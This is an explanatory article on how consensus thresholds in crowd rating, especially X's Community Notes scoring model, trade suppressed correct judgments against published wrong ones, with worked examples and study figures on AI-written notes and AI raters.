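# The hidden cost of consensus thresholds in crowd-based oversight of AI outputs

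## What a cross-group agreement rule does, and the errors it trades

Anyone who collects judgments from many people or AI models needs a rule for deciding when a judgment counts. Most such rules set a consensus threshold, a level of agreement that a judgment must reach before it takes effect. The judgment may be that a chatbot's answer contains an invented fact, or that a social media post is misleading. A high threshold keeps out careless and partisan judgments, but it also keeps out some correct ones, because a correct judgment may not persuade most people, or people in every camp.

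A cross-group agreement rule is a threshold under which a judgment takes effect only if raters from groups that usually disagree support it. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, where volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to the public only when raters who normally disagree have found it helpful, and an algorithm infers from past ratings who normally disagrees. Researchers call this approach bridging, which means ranking or selecting content by the support it gets across opposed groups rather than by total support. Facebook, Instagram and Threads now have a similar system, which Meta's *Community Notes* describes as explicitly not majority rule.

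The rule already applies to a good deal of AI output. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that write notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026. Human raters decide which AI-written notes appear, under the same rule that applies to notes by people.

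### Other thresholds, and what happens when nobody agrees

The simplest alternative is a pooled majority, which counts all raters together, regardless of group. The threshold can also be set above half. Birdwatch, the pilot that became Community Notes, at first recommended a note when 84% of its ratings were "helpful". In *Birdwatch* (2022), Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues described the cross-group algorithm that replaced this rule. Pooled thresholds are common in labelling AI answers. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI answers stay faithful to their source documents, two people first labelled each sample. If they disagreed, two more joined, and a label needed three of the four votes. If no label got three, the researchers brought in another two people.

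Unanimity is the strictest threshold. American juries must be unanimous to convict someone of a felony, and some researchers apply the same test to labels. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents act in risky situations, three people independently labelled each sampled thought or action of an agent. All three agreed on 165 items, two agreed on 67, and 11 ended in a tie. Requiring unanimity would have left 78 of the 243 items without a label, compared with 11 under a majority rule. The team gave the unresolved cases to reviewers for adjudication, which means settling a disagreement by further examination or discussion instead of by counting votes.

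Language models can also act as raters. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), several different language models answer the same problem, and a model in training learns only from its own solutions that match the answer its peers agree on.

Every threshold also needs a default outcome for when raters do not reach it. On Meta's platforms, the default is that no note appears. The same thing happens when raters agree that a note is unhelpful, so readers cannot tell a rejected note from a deadlocked one. Parisi and Singh (2025) point out in *Juries in flux* that a hung jury amounts to an acquittal if prosecutors do not retry the case. The default determines which mistake a strict threshold produces. A strict threshold protects bad AI answers if a company leaves answers up until raters agree that they are faulty, but it blocks good answers if the company holds them back until raters approve them.

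Defaults are also common. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of notes that a language model wrote for X, raters accepted 13.07% of the model's notes, rejected 1.12%, and reached no verdict on the other 86% or so.

### Two errors and a worked example

A threshold can let a wrong judgment through or hold a correct one back. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, gave these errors names that suit any rating system. The suppression rate is the share of correct judgments that the rule fails to let through. The pollution rate is the share of judgments let through that are wrong. Because the denominators differ, an operator can measure pollution from the published judgments alone, but measuring suppression also requires knowing which unpublished judgments are correct.

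With a fixed set of raters, raising the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derived this for committees that vote on projects. Each extra vote required makes the committee less likely to accept a project, whether good or bad. This result does not settle how much one error rises as the other falls, but a small example shows that the increase can be large.

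Suppose someone proposes a correction to an AI answer, and five raters from group A and five from group B vote on it independently. The correction is right, but it goes against what people in group B tend to believe. Each A rater supports it with probability 0.9 and each B rater with probability 0.35. One possible rule requires a majority in each group, or at least three of five votes. Group A reaches a majority 99% of the time and group B only 23.5% of the time, so the correction passes with probability 0.99 × 0.235, or about 23%. A pooled majority requires any six of the ten votes. Group A usually provides four or five, so one or two from group B are enough, and the correction passes 73% of the time.

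Now suppose a wrong correction appeals to group A's prejudices, so each A rater supports it with probability 0.7 and each B rater with probability 0.1. A pooled majority rule passes it 10% of the time, while a rule requiring a majority in each group passes it 0.7% of the time. The table adds two other thresholds and assumes equal numbers of correct and wrong corrections.

| Rule | Correct ones passed | Wrong ones passed | Suppression rate | Pollution rate |
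|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled majority (6 of 10) | 73% | 10% | 27% | 12% |
| Pooled, 7 of 10 | 42% | 1.7% | 58% | 4% |
| Majority in each group | 23% | 0.7% | 77% | 3% |
| Unanimity (10 of 10) | 0.3% | under 0.001% | 99.7% | under 0.1% |

Requiring a majority in each group instead of a pooled majority raises the share of passed corrections that are right from 88% to 97%. But it also withholds about two thirds of the correct ones that used to pass, which looking only at passed corrections would miss. The share of withheld corrections that are correct rises from 23% to 44%.

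### When the stricter rule pays

Out of 100 correct and 100 wrong corrections, the stricter rule stops 9.4 wrong ones and loses 49.4 correct ones. The break-even ratio is 49.4 / 9.4, or about 5.3, so the stricter rule is worth having only if accepting one wrong correction does more harm than losing about 5.3 correct ones.

That figure depends on the mix of what comes in. If a share α of proposals is correct, the condition becomes

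cost of a wrong acceptance ÷ cost of a correct omission > 5.3 × α / (1 − α).

The break-even ratio rises to 21 when four proposals in five are correct and drops to 1.3 when only one in five is. A strict rule therefore suits a system where most proposals are bad, and it gets harder to justify as they improve. If an operator keeps the same threshold while better writers, human or AI, join the system, the rule rejects more correct proposals for each incorrect one it blocks.

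Sah and Stiglitz showed the same dependence more generally. They combined the share of good projects and the stakes into one number, β, which is the expected loss from bad projects divided by the expected gain from good ones, before any screening. A simple majority is optimal when β equals 1 and members are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one. If β is above 1 and members are more likely to accept a bad project than to reject a good one, the best threshold is higher than a majority. The raters in the example make the two errors at similar rates. On average, they reject a correction 37.5% of the time when it is right and accept it 40% of the time when it is wrong. Consistent with this result, the pooled majority is the best rule in the table when the two errors are equally harmful and right and wrong corrections are equally common.

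William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court facing the example's odds should take the stricter rule, because ten is comfortably above the required ratio of 5.3. If four defendants in five were guilty, the required ratio would be 21, and the same court should reject the stricter rule. It is hard to see why a wrong note under a post, or a wrong label on a chatbot's answer, should be ten times as bad as a missing one, though for some subjects it may be.

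The table also leaves it unclear why a rule should require agreement across groups. Of the corrections that pass, 96% are right under a pooled threshold of seven votes and 97% under the cross-group rule, but the pooled threshold passes 42% of the correct corrections and the cross-group rule only 23%. Moving from seven pooled votes to a majority in each group blocks about 19 more correct corrections for every additional wrong one it stops.

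The example gives each group five seats, but that balance isn't guaranteed when raters choose what to rate. If eight of the ten raters come from group A, a pooled majority passes the wrong correction 60% of the time, and even the seven-vote threshold passes it 31% of the time. The main merit of a cross-group rule is that it removes the advantage of turning up in numbers, which matters most where one group can flood the vote. Where an operator can pick a balanced panel, as a company hiring annotators can, a modestly higher pooled threshold may provide most of the same benefit with fewer drawbacks.

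### Condorcet's theorem and its assumptions

The usual argument for trusting a crowd's vote is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a question with one right and one wrong answer, when voters make errors independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% of the time with 101. The theorem also assumes that people vote as they believe, which jurors under a unanimity rule may have reason not to do.

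In the example, the raters meet the competence condition on average, with 62.5% support for the correct correction, but group B does not, with 35%. Adding raters therefore makes a pooled majority more likely to pass the correct correction and the majority-in-each-group rule less likely to pass it. With 25 raters in each group instead of five, a pooled majority passes the correct correction about 98% of the time and the wrong one about 2% of the time. The majority-in-each-group rule passes the correct one only 6% of the time, because a larger sample of group B reflects its mistaken view more reliably, and a cross-group rule withholds a correction that either group's majority rejects.

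The other weak point is the assumption that raters judge independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) stresses that a secret ballot does not ensure this, because voters who never speak to each other may still be misled by the same evidence. This possibility is the best theoretical support for cross-group rules, because if people in one camp share sources, the camp's tenth vote adds little to its first, while a vote from the other camp adds new information. But shared sources also make the rule less reliable. If the five B raters in the example rely on one source and vote as a block, the cross-group rule passes 35% of the correct corrections and 8% of the wrong ones, and the share of passed corrections that are right falls from 97% to 81%. The pooled majority gives 78%, so the cross-group rule's lead shrinks from about nine percentage points to about three.

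AI raters can also agree on wrong answers. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared the answers of three vision-language models, which take both images and text, on a multiple-choice benchmark of 1,500 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, against 26–27% by chance. On 134 questions, every model with a readable answer agreed on an option that the official key marked wrong. Some of these may be errors in the key and some may be errors the models share. The vote alone cannot separate them, so the researchers call the questions only candidates for relabelling.

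Agreement among different models is still a better training signal than agreement among samples from one model. In *LLMs as a Jury*, training a model on solutions that matched the consensus of its peer models raised its score on a mathematics test by 4.5 points, close to the 5.5 points from training on the true answers. Training on the model's own most frequent answer raised the score by only 1.5 points, because resampling one model repeats its systematic mistakes.

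### Contested items and items with too few ratings

A judgment can miss the threshold because raters split along group lines (a contested item) or because it has too few ratings for any rule to act on (an under-rated item). Both end in the default outcome, and X labels both "Needs More Ratings", which is sound advice only for under-rated items. As the example with 25 raters per group showed, more ratings can ensure that a contested item never reaches the threshold.

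Miller and colleagues report that 54% of the notes on X that have no verdict have fewer than ten ratings, which is in effect the minimum for publication. Some of these would be contested if enough people rated them. Even among human-written notes that have at least ten ratings or a verdict, raters accept only 10.4% and reject 9.0%, which leaves about four in five undecided. Not all of those are contested, since raters on both sides may have found a note mediocre.

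*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that X publishes 7.76% of notes written in Greek, compared with 10.85% of all notes. The gap reflects a shortage of ratings, not a rule that treats a small language community unfairly. The median Greek note has 19 ratings, while the median note overall has 37. Adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate is 11.68%, which is statistically no different from the global rate. The remedy is therefore more Greek-speaking raters rather than a looser rule.

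A shortage of ratings can cause many helpful notes to be held back, even without political disagreement. Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were helpful. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm held back 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse as on X, it held back more than 40% in every condition with honest raters, including those without polarisation. The simulations also differed in how much note quality varied, so sparse ratings may not explain the whole gap.

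### Why the loss stays out of sight

If X publishes a wrong note, some readers will complain, take a screenshot or write to a journalist. Almost nobody outside the pool of volunteers sees a correct note that X withholds, and the post it should have appeared under looks like any other post that nobody thought to correct. Andreou and Sirivianos observe that neither kind of failure, the contested note or the under-rated one, is visible in the platform's own output.

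Operators respond to the errors they hear about. Wojcik and colleagues wrote that they valued precision (few bad notes shown) over recall (few good notes missed), because of the risks that low-quality notes posed to Birdwatch's "community and reputation". That concern is reasonable for a new product, but only the bad notes shown affect its reputation. Meta's procedures also lean toward catching bad notes. A user can ask for an additional review of a note published on their post, but Meta lists no equivalent for the writer of a note that never appeared.

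Operators can measure pollution by having a competent checker review a sample of published judgments. To measure suppression, they need a sample of withheld judgments and a standard of correctness that does not depend on the raters' agreement, and they seldom make this check. Unmeasured suppression could get worse if AI models are trained on the results. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes training note-writing models on the community's ratings. A model trained only on the rule's verdicts would treat a correct note that group B blocked as a failure and write fewer like it.

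### Where there is no fact to be right about

This arithmetic assumes that some judgments are correct whatever the raters think. A minority-correct rating is one that is right by an independent standard although most raters, or most of one group, disagree with it. Without such a standard, neither the term nor a suppression rate has any meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about jury theorems, which apply only where there is a right answer that does not depend on how the group decides. People disagree about whether moral and political questions have such answers, but often the problem is simpler, and voters have not been told which question they are answering.

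Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs human raters prefer, mixes questions of taste with questions of fact. If three raters in ten prefer the blunter of two replies, a developer may want to respect their minority taste, but siding with the other seven doesn't suppress a truth. If three raters in ten notice that a reply cites a court case that does not exist, they are right and the other seven are wrong. A reward model, which learns from such ratings to score outputs during training, receives the same three-to-seven split in both cases.

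Community Notes mixes the two by design. Wojcik and colleagues wanted notes that inform readers and that a broad cross-section of people finds helpful, and gave the example of a well-sourced note that some raters dismiss as combative. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, object that such a system treats facts as negotiable and can suppress a fact-check on a politically sensitive claim even when the verdict is clear. The objection is strong when a claim has a checkable answer, but weaker when a note is accurate yet sneering or irrelevant, because raters may have good reason to reject it. An estimate that counts every accurate withheld note as a loss will therefore be too high.

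## Community Notes on X: how notes are selected and which are held back

X selects notes by fitting a statistical model to all the volunteers' ratings. X releases the code and the ratings, so outside researchers can rerun the selection and examine the notes that readers never saw.

### How a note gets its score

A rater marks a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and X records the rating as 1, 0.5 or 0. The model predicts each rating from four terms:

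predicted rating = global mean + rater leniency + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor).

Every predicted rating starts from the global mean. Rater leniency is positive for people who rate notes "helpful" freely and negative for harsh raters. The rater factor and the note factor are positions on a single scale of viewpoint. Their product raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the part of a note's appeal that neither leniency nor viewpoint accounts for, and X treats it as the note's helpfulness.

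X estimates all these numbers together by bringing the predictions as close as possible to the actual ratings. The estimation covers about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*), and X repeats it every hour. The main scorer publishes a note if its intercept is at least 0.40 and its factor lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The note must also meet smaller requirements, such as a minimum of five ratings and a minimum surplus of "helpful" over "not helpful" ratings. The scorer also drops raters whose ratings often went against the final verdicts, which gives raters a reason to anticipate how others will rate. New ratings can change a verdict until X locks it two weeks after the author submits the note.

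To simplify, suppose the global mean and leniency sum to 0.2 for every rater, and raters form two equal camps with factors of +1 and −1. If everyone marks a note "helpful", an intercept of 0.8 and a note factor of 0 reproduce the ratings exactly, and the note passes. If one camp says "helpful" and the other "not helpful", the best fit is an intercept of 0.3 and a note factor of 0.5, so the note fails both conditions. The predictions are then 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the camp that likes the note and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the other.

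If the approving camp cast 90% of the ratings, a majority vote over all ratings would easily pass the note. The model can still reproduce every rating with an intercept of 0.3 and a factor of 0.5, so the extra votes do not help the note.

The inferred scale matched the main political divide in all 13 countries examined in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026). The study analysed all 1.9 million notes that X had released by March 2025 and compared the scale with independent estimates of users' politics. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fall on one side of zero, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members fall on the other.

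### Why the threshold also depends on the number of ratings

X adds a penalty for large values to the fit, so that a handful of ratings cannot produce an extreme score. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors (0.15 against 0.03), and Laprevotte works out what this does to a note. The residual of a rating is the part that the global mean, leniency and viewpoint leave unexplained. For a note with a factor of 0 in the simplified case, a "helpful" rating has a residual of 0.8 and a "not helpful" rating has one of −0.2. Without a penalty, the note intercept would be the average residual. With it,

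note intercept = mean residual × k / (k + 8.97),

where k is the number of ratings. The effect is the same as adding about nine "ghost" ratings, each with a residual of zero, to the real ones. To reach 0.40, a note therefore needs a mean residual of at least

0.40 × (1 + 8.97 / k).

That is 0.76 at 10 ratings and 0.47 at 50. The table converts the requirement into votes under the simplifying assumptions that the two camps cast equal numbers of ratings and that every rating is either "helpful" or "not helpful". The last column shows how much support a note needs from one camp when everyone in the other camp rates it "helpful".

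| Ratings | Mean residual needed | "Helpful" ratings needed | Needed from the second camp if the first is unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.12 | impossible | impossible |
| 10 | 0.76 | 10 | 5 of 5 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 16 | 6 of 10 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 34 | 9 of 25 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 64 | 14 of 50 |

A single "not helpful" rating blocks a note with ten ratings, which is in effect the minimum for publication. A note with 100 ratings can have 36 "not helpful" ratings and still pass. The formula therefore requires almost unanimous support when few people have rated a note, but is less strict than requiring a majority in each group when many have. The accurate correction in the earlier worked example, which 90% of group A and 35% of group B supported, would pass under X's formula once it had 144 ratings in those proportions, but it would never pass if group B's support were 25%.

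This assumes that both camps rate the note. Suppose only the +1 camp does, and everyone in it rates the note "helpful". The model can attribute the extra 0.8 to the note's helpfulness (its intercept) or to its viewpoint (its factor). Because the penalty on the factor is a fifth as large as the penalty on the intercept, five sixths of the 0.8 goes to the factor and only one sixth, or 0.13, to the intercept. More ratings from that camp alone will not raise the intercept to 0.40.

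A mildly favourable rating can hurt a note's chances of publication. Each new rating raises the total of residuals that the note needs by 0.40, so a rating with a residual below 0.40 leaves the note further from publication. In the simplified case, "somewhat helpful" has a residual of 0.3, so it counts against the note. Laprevotte points out that a mildly favourable rating can therefore push a note from just above the threshold to below it.

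Real raters differ in leniency and viewpoint, and X runs several other scorers alongside the main one. Since November 2025, X has used one of them to publish some notes with fewer ratings than the main scorer requires. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the main scorer, 59.2% of the notes that X published meet both the intercept and the factor conditions. X published some of the rest through other routes, and some miss the conditions because the reconstruction is imperfect.

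### Which topics reach readers

In the data that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied, X displayed 11.97% of the notes in which a volunteer called a post misleading. Raters rejected 2.81%, and the remaining 85.22% never got a verdict. These figures exclude notes in which a volunteer argued that a post needed no correction, because X does not intend to display those.

X displayed notes about elections less often than notes overall. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the two rates over the period from a month before each vote to a week after it. In the United States in 2024, X displayed 6.9% of election notes, less than half the 14.7% rate for all notes. The rate for election notes was about a quarter lower than the overall rate in the British general election of 2024 (8.2% against 10.9%), the French legislative elections of the same year (12.8% against 16.8%) and the German federal election of 2025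 (8.6% against 11.9%). X displayed 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation.

The pattern also appears in individual accounts. Of Elon Musk's posts that had proposed notes, 3% ended up displaying one, compared with under 0.1% for Kamala Harris's campaign account.

Andreou and Sirivianos give a finer breakdown, using keywords to sort notes from a June 2026 data release into ten topics. The last column of the table is the average distance of a topic's notes from the neutral point of the political scale, so a higher number means the notes divided raters more.

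| Topic | Notes | Share displayed | Political division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 80,515 | 27.2% | 0.27 |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,183 | 22.2% | 0.25 |
| AI and technology | 42,665 | 21.7% | 0.28 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 38,589 | 12.6% | 0.31 |
| Guns | 11,640 | 11.3% | 0.43 |
| COVID and vaccines | 45,692 | 9.0% | 0.44 |
| Climate | 12,247 | 8.7% | 0.48 |
| Elections | 127,544 | 7.4% | 0.50 |
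| Immigration | 26,955 | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Israel and Gaza | 100,619 | 6.3% | 0.40 |

The keywords matched only 21% of all notes and favour English. The scam category also includes words such as "fake" and "hoax", which may be why its rate is lower than Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's 39%. But the topics fall in the same order in both studies. X displays proposed notes about scams at about four times the rate of those about Israel and Gaza.

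These rates also reflect the quality of the notes and whether raters thought they were needed, so they are not suppression rates. A note about a fake giveaway usually states a plain fact that no group wants to disbelieve. Notes about politicians are often worse. Poynter (2024), the American journalism institute, looked at notes on posts about the 2024 election and described one large group as "banal bickering". Raters can also reject a note without disputing it. In 2023, X added a rating that lets contributors mark a note as unnecessary, typically because the post expresses an opinion and makes no checkable claim (*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, 2025).

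If American election notes had been as good as the rest, the drop from 14.7% to 6.9% would mean the rule held back about half the election notes readers should have seen. Neither study judged the notes' accuracy, so some unknown part of that drop is due to bad notes.

### A second kind of disagreement

X displays notes about Israel and Gaza about half as often as notes about guns, even though the notes about Israel and Gaza divide raters less along party lines. Political division therefore does not fully explain the table. Andreou and Sirivianos think part of the reason is a disagreement among raters that X's model does not represent.

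They refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and gave each rater and note two viewpoint coordinates instead of one. To check that the second coordinate was real, they tested models on ratings held out of the fit. On a smaller, later release of the data, the typical error was 0.377 with no viewpoint term, 0.309 with one coordinate, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three, so the second coordinate was worth adding but a third hardly helped.

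In a more demanding test, Andreou and Sirivianos checked whether the added coordinate describes people or only the subjects of notes. They removed all ratings of notes on COVID and Ukraine, estimated raters' positions from the other eight topics, and used those positions to predict the missing ratings. The added coordinate reduced the prediction error by 0.064 for COVID and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the main coordinate did for either topic. The reduction disappeared when they shuffled the positions among raters.

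They interpret this axis as trust in institutions, such as health agencies, official statistics and the mainstream press. Two people who vote the same way may disagree about whether a government health agency is worth citing. But nobody asked the raters whom they trust, and some of the difference follows region and language. The test on COVID and Ukraine shows that a second viewpoint carries over between topics, but it doesn't establish that this viewpoint is trust in institutions.

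Notes that divide raters along the trust axis are much less likely to be published. Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth of notes that least divided raters politically and kept those with at least 100 ratings. Of these, X published 71.5% of the notes that caused little division over trust and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Because all these notes had at least 100 ratings, a shortage of raters cannot be the main cause of the gap. Without that minimum, the figures are 45.8% and 2.7%, so part of the raw gap does arise because notes that divide raters over trust attract fewer ratings.

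These notes also have low intercepts in the two-coordinate fit, so replacing X's one-dimensional model with that one would not get them published under the present rule. The one-dimensional model does, however, miss that people at one end of the trust axis find the notes helpful. X could use that information to require agreement across both divides, which would result in even fewer published notes than now, or to accept agreement across either one, which would result in more.

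The gap also doesn't measure how many correct notes X withholds, because a sound vaccine note that distrustful raters dismiss can end up with the same coordinates as a vague note that only enthusiasts like. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of the withheld notes may simply be less helpful. But their result shows that a note can appeal across party lines, collect plenty of ratings and still be withheld because of who trusts its sources.

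### Too few ratings or too much disagreement

The label "Needs More Ratings" is accurate for a large minority of undecided notes. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that passed every condition in the reconstructed main scorer except the intercept condition. Of these, 33.7% had a mean residual above 0.40, so they would pass if they received enough more ratings like those they already had.

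Notes in that third seldom get the ratings they still need. Of those at least 180 days old, 44.3% received no further rating from an established rater after their first day, and 68.8% received none after their third. Raters move on with the news, and the notes remain one day of favorable ratings short of publication. Laprevotte proposes a different publication rule partly to recover such notes.

The other two thirds would fall short however many similar ratings they got, but this doesn't show that raters disagreed along group lines, since many of these notes may have struck everyone as mediocre. The sample also leaves out the most one-sided notes, whose factor is 0.5 or more, and notes with fewer than five ratings. Miller and colleagues' figure, that 54% of notes without a verdict have fewer than ten ratings, covers the lightly rated notes better, but it doesn't show how many would have split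 the raters if more people had rated them. A fair reading is that a lack of ratings accounts for a third to a half of the undecided notes, and that the rest are a mix of contested and unimpressive notes in unknown proportions.

More ratings would help only up to a point. X publishes just 18.3% of notes with at least 50 ratings, according to Andreou and Sirivianos.

Simulations can separate causes that are mixed together in real data. In the sparse-ratings experiments of Truong and colleagues, which used 20,000 notes and about 1.8 million ratings from 10,750 raters, the suppression rate rose from a minimum of about 40% to more than 80% when honest raters varied widely in leniency. The algorithm then had trouble distinguishing good notes from notes with lenient raters. The pollution rate fell with polarisation among raters but rose with polarisation among notes, reaching almost 80% at the extreme,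 so a strict threshold does not guarantee that published notes are good when ratings are sparse. A small minority of dishonest raters can also keep good notes from readers by marking them down.

The simulations count a note as helpful if its true intercept and true factor would meet X's own conditions. A correct note that one camp honestly rejects may not meet them, in which case withholding it would not count as an error. The simulated rate therefore excludes whatever X loses because one side refuses to accept a fact. The loss from sparse ratings may be smaller today, however, because X's additional scorer for lightly rated notes appeared in the same month as the paper.

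### Who decided that the withheld notes were right

*Rated Not Helpful* (2024), a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, is the best-known count of accurate notes that X did not display before the 2024 American election. It drew on election-related notes from January to August 2024. It included only posts whose notes had more than 150 ratings in total and which made a claim that independent fact-checkers had found false or misleading. Of the 283 posts that met these criteria, 209 (74%) had an accurate note proposed by a volunteer that X was not displaying. Those 209 posts had 2.2 billion views.

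The group describes this as 74% of accurate notes going unseen, but the 74% is a share of all 283 misleading posts, including some on which nobody had proposed an accurate note. X displayed a note on 20 of the posts. If all 20 notes were accurate, 229 posts had an accurate note, and X withheld it on 91% of them. The 74% figure therefore probably understates how often X withheld accurate notes in this sample.

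But the sample included only posts whose notes had gathered more than 150 ratings. People are fighting over such posts, so the figure is a poor guide to notes in general. The group's own staff judged the accuracy, and they were not neutral. X had sued the group, and Engadget's *X’s Community Notes feature has one job* (2024) called it one of X's most vocal opponents. Still, the criteria were reasonable. A note had to explain what was wrong with the post, link to a reputable fact-check and agree with it. Most of the 209 notes were therefore probably correct, though they may not have been fair in tone or well written.

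The accuracy of notes is easier to judge in a case from June 2026. After the mayoral primary in Los Angeles, posts claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in one update of the count. The Associated Press's feed had loaded the update in two parts, a minute apart, and someone had taken a screenshot in between. Pratt received 21,870 votes across the two parts, more than either main rival. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim and had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly debunked the claim, but X displayed none of them.

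DiResta used a public dashboard that tracks proposed notes, and it classed nearly all of these notes as deadlocked rather than short of ratings. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* describes the dashboard. The raters did not agree even though the county's records settled the question and a federal prosecutor appointed by the Trump administration had publicly called the claim false.

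The suppression rate was 100%, measured against the county's count. The rule also stopped wrong notes. Eight of the 60 argued that the claim was true, and a note drafted by X's own AI tool at first treated the screenshot as confirmation. But publishing all 60 notes would have given readers about six correct notes for each wrong one (51 to eight). In the earlier worked example, if 85% of proposals were correct, the stricter rule would be better only if one wrong acceptance did more than about 30 times the harm of one omission.

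Counting notes overstates what readers lost, because a post needs only one good correction and at most 29 posts here went without one. The case shows that party loyalty can block a correction on a plain matter of record, but it can't show how often that happens, because DiResta chose it knowing the system had failed.

### When no note appears at all

In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, looked at X posts spreading false claims about the American midterm elections. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 13 posts carried a note and 93.1% did not, which implies a sample of just under 190. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) adds that posts spreading 23 of the 27 false claims went without a note. Musk's account had promoted at least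 four of the claims, and none of its posts promoting them had a note.

This number and the 91% derived from the 2024 count measure different things. NewsGuard started from false posts, while the 2024 researchers started from posts on which volunteers had already proposed notes. A post in NewsGuard's sample may lack a note because raters deadlocked, the note was still waiting for ratings, or nobody wrote one.

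Often, no one proposes a note at all. X lets users request a note on a post, and by March 2025 they had done so for 1.91 million posts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that volunteers proposed a note on only 12.5% of them. Most of the posts had a single request, and many probably needed no correction. Still, the consensus threshold can't safely be blamed for every uncorrected falsehood. Posts without a proposed note need more writers, human or AI, because a looser threshold would not help them.

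None of these counts rests on a random sample of withheld notes that someone has checked for accuracy. Some arithmetic can still narrow the range. X displays about 12% of notes that call a post misleading and withholds 88%. Suppose all the displayed notes are correct, and let w be the share of withheld notes that are correct too. Then

suppression rate = 0.88w / (0.88w + 0.12).

If one withheld note in ten is correct, the suppression rate is 42%. If one in four is, it is 65%, and if half are, it is 79%. For the rate to be below 10%, no more than about 1.5% of the withheld notes could be correct, which is hard to believe when a third of Laprevotte's near misses already have ratings good enough for publication. (If some displayed notes are wrong, the suppression rate is higher still.)

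A post may have several withheld notes, or a withheld note alongside one that is displayed, so the loss to readers could be smaller than the loss of notes, though it does not seem to be much smaller. Truong and colleagues cite a count in which 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note eventually displayed one. If that figure replaces the 12%, and one in ten of the remaining posts had a correct note, the suppression rate is 39%.

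### What the strict threshold buys

One argument for X's rule is that the notes it publishes are mostly accurate. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and another which found that notes agreed with professional fact-checks far more often than they disagreed. If the vaccine result is typical, the pollution rate is about 2%, far lower than in the worst of the simulations.

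Readers across the political spectrum also appear to trust the notes, according to *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank. Research that Laprevotte cites found that people trust notes more than bare warning labels, mainly because a note explains what is wrong. In the studies Laprevotte collects, displaying a note reduced resharing of a misleading post by 45–62%. Engadget mentions research in which authors deleted their posts 80% more often after a note appeared.

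These are real benefits, and a rule that let in many partisan notes could undo them. ISD argues that the features that make the system credible also make it slow and weak on polarising subjects, which would mean that X cannot avoid the losses without giving up some trust. That may be right, but the studies do not compare notes chosen under a strict threshold with notes chosen under a looser one. They compare a displayed note with no note or with a warning label. ISD credits the trust to the bottom-up design, the openness and the explanations, and X could keep all three while accepting notes with an intercept of 0.35.

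The resharing figures also imply a loss when X withholds a correct note, because the falsehood then spreads further than it would have with the note displayed. The more effective displayed notes are at slowing falsehoods, the larger this loss is.

Even the notes that pass achieve less than the 45–62% suggests, because raters need time to agree. In early 2025 the median displayed note appeared 15 hours and 17 minutes after the post. Studies that Laprevotte cites found that roughly 80% of a post's engagement had usually happened before its note became visible. In the 2024 election count, the 20 posts with displayed notes had about 50 million views, while their notes had just under 4 million. The suppression rate counts a correct note that passes a day late as a success, although most of the post's audience will not have seen it.

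The strongest reason for caution is that some proposed notes are wrong and do harm. Columbia Journalism Review describes a false note about protest footage that set off accusations of manipulation against the broadcaster MSNBC. That note had not passed the threshold, but someone took a screenshot before raters had finished evaluating it, and the screenshot spread. A stricter publication rule could not have prevented this, because contributors can see every proposed note.

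## How raters behave when they are scored against the consensus

The estimates of X's losses above treat the volunteers' ratings as fixed. But if being scored leads volunteers to change their ratings or avoid some notes, part of the loss happens before the algorithm runs, and rerunning it on the published ratings cannot recover that part. X has tied volunteers' standing to the final verdicts on notes since September 2022, when the company was still Twitter.

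### How the scoring works

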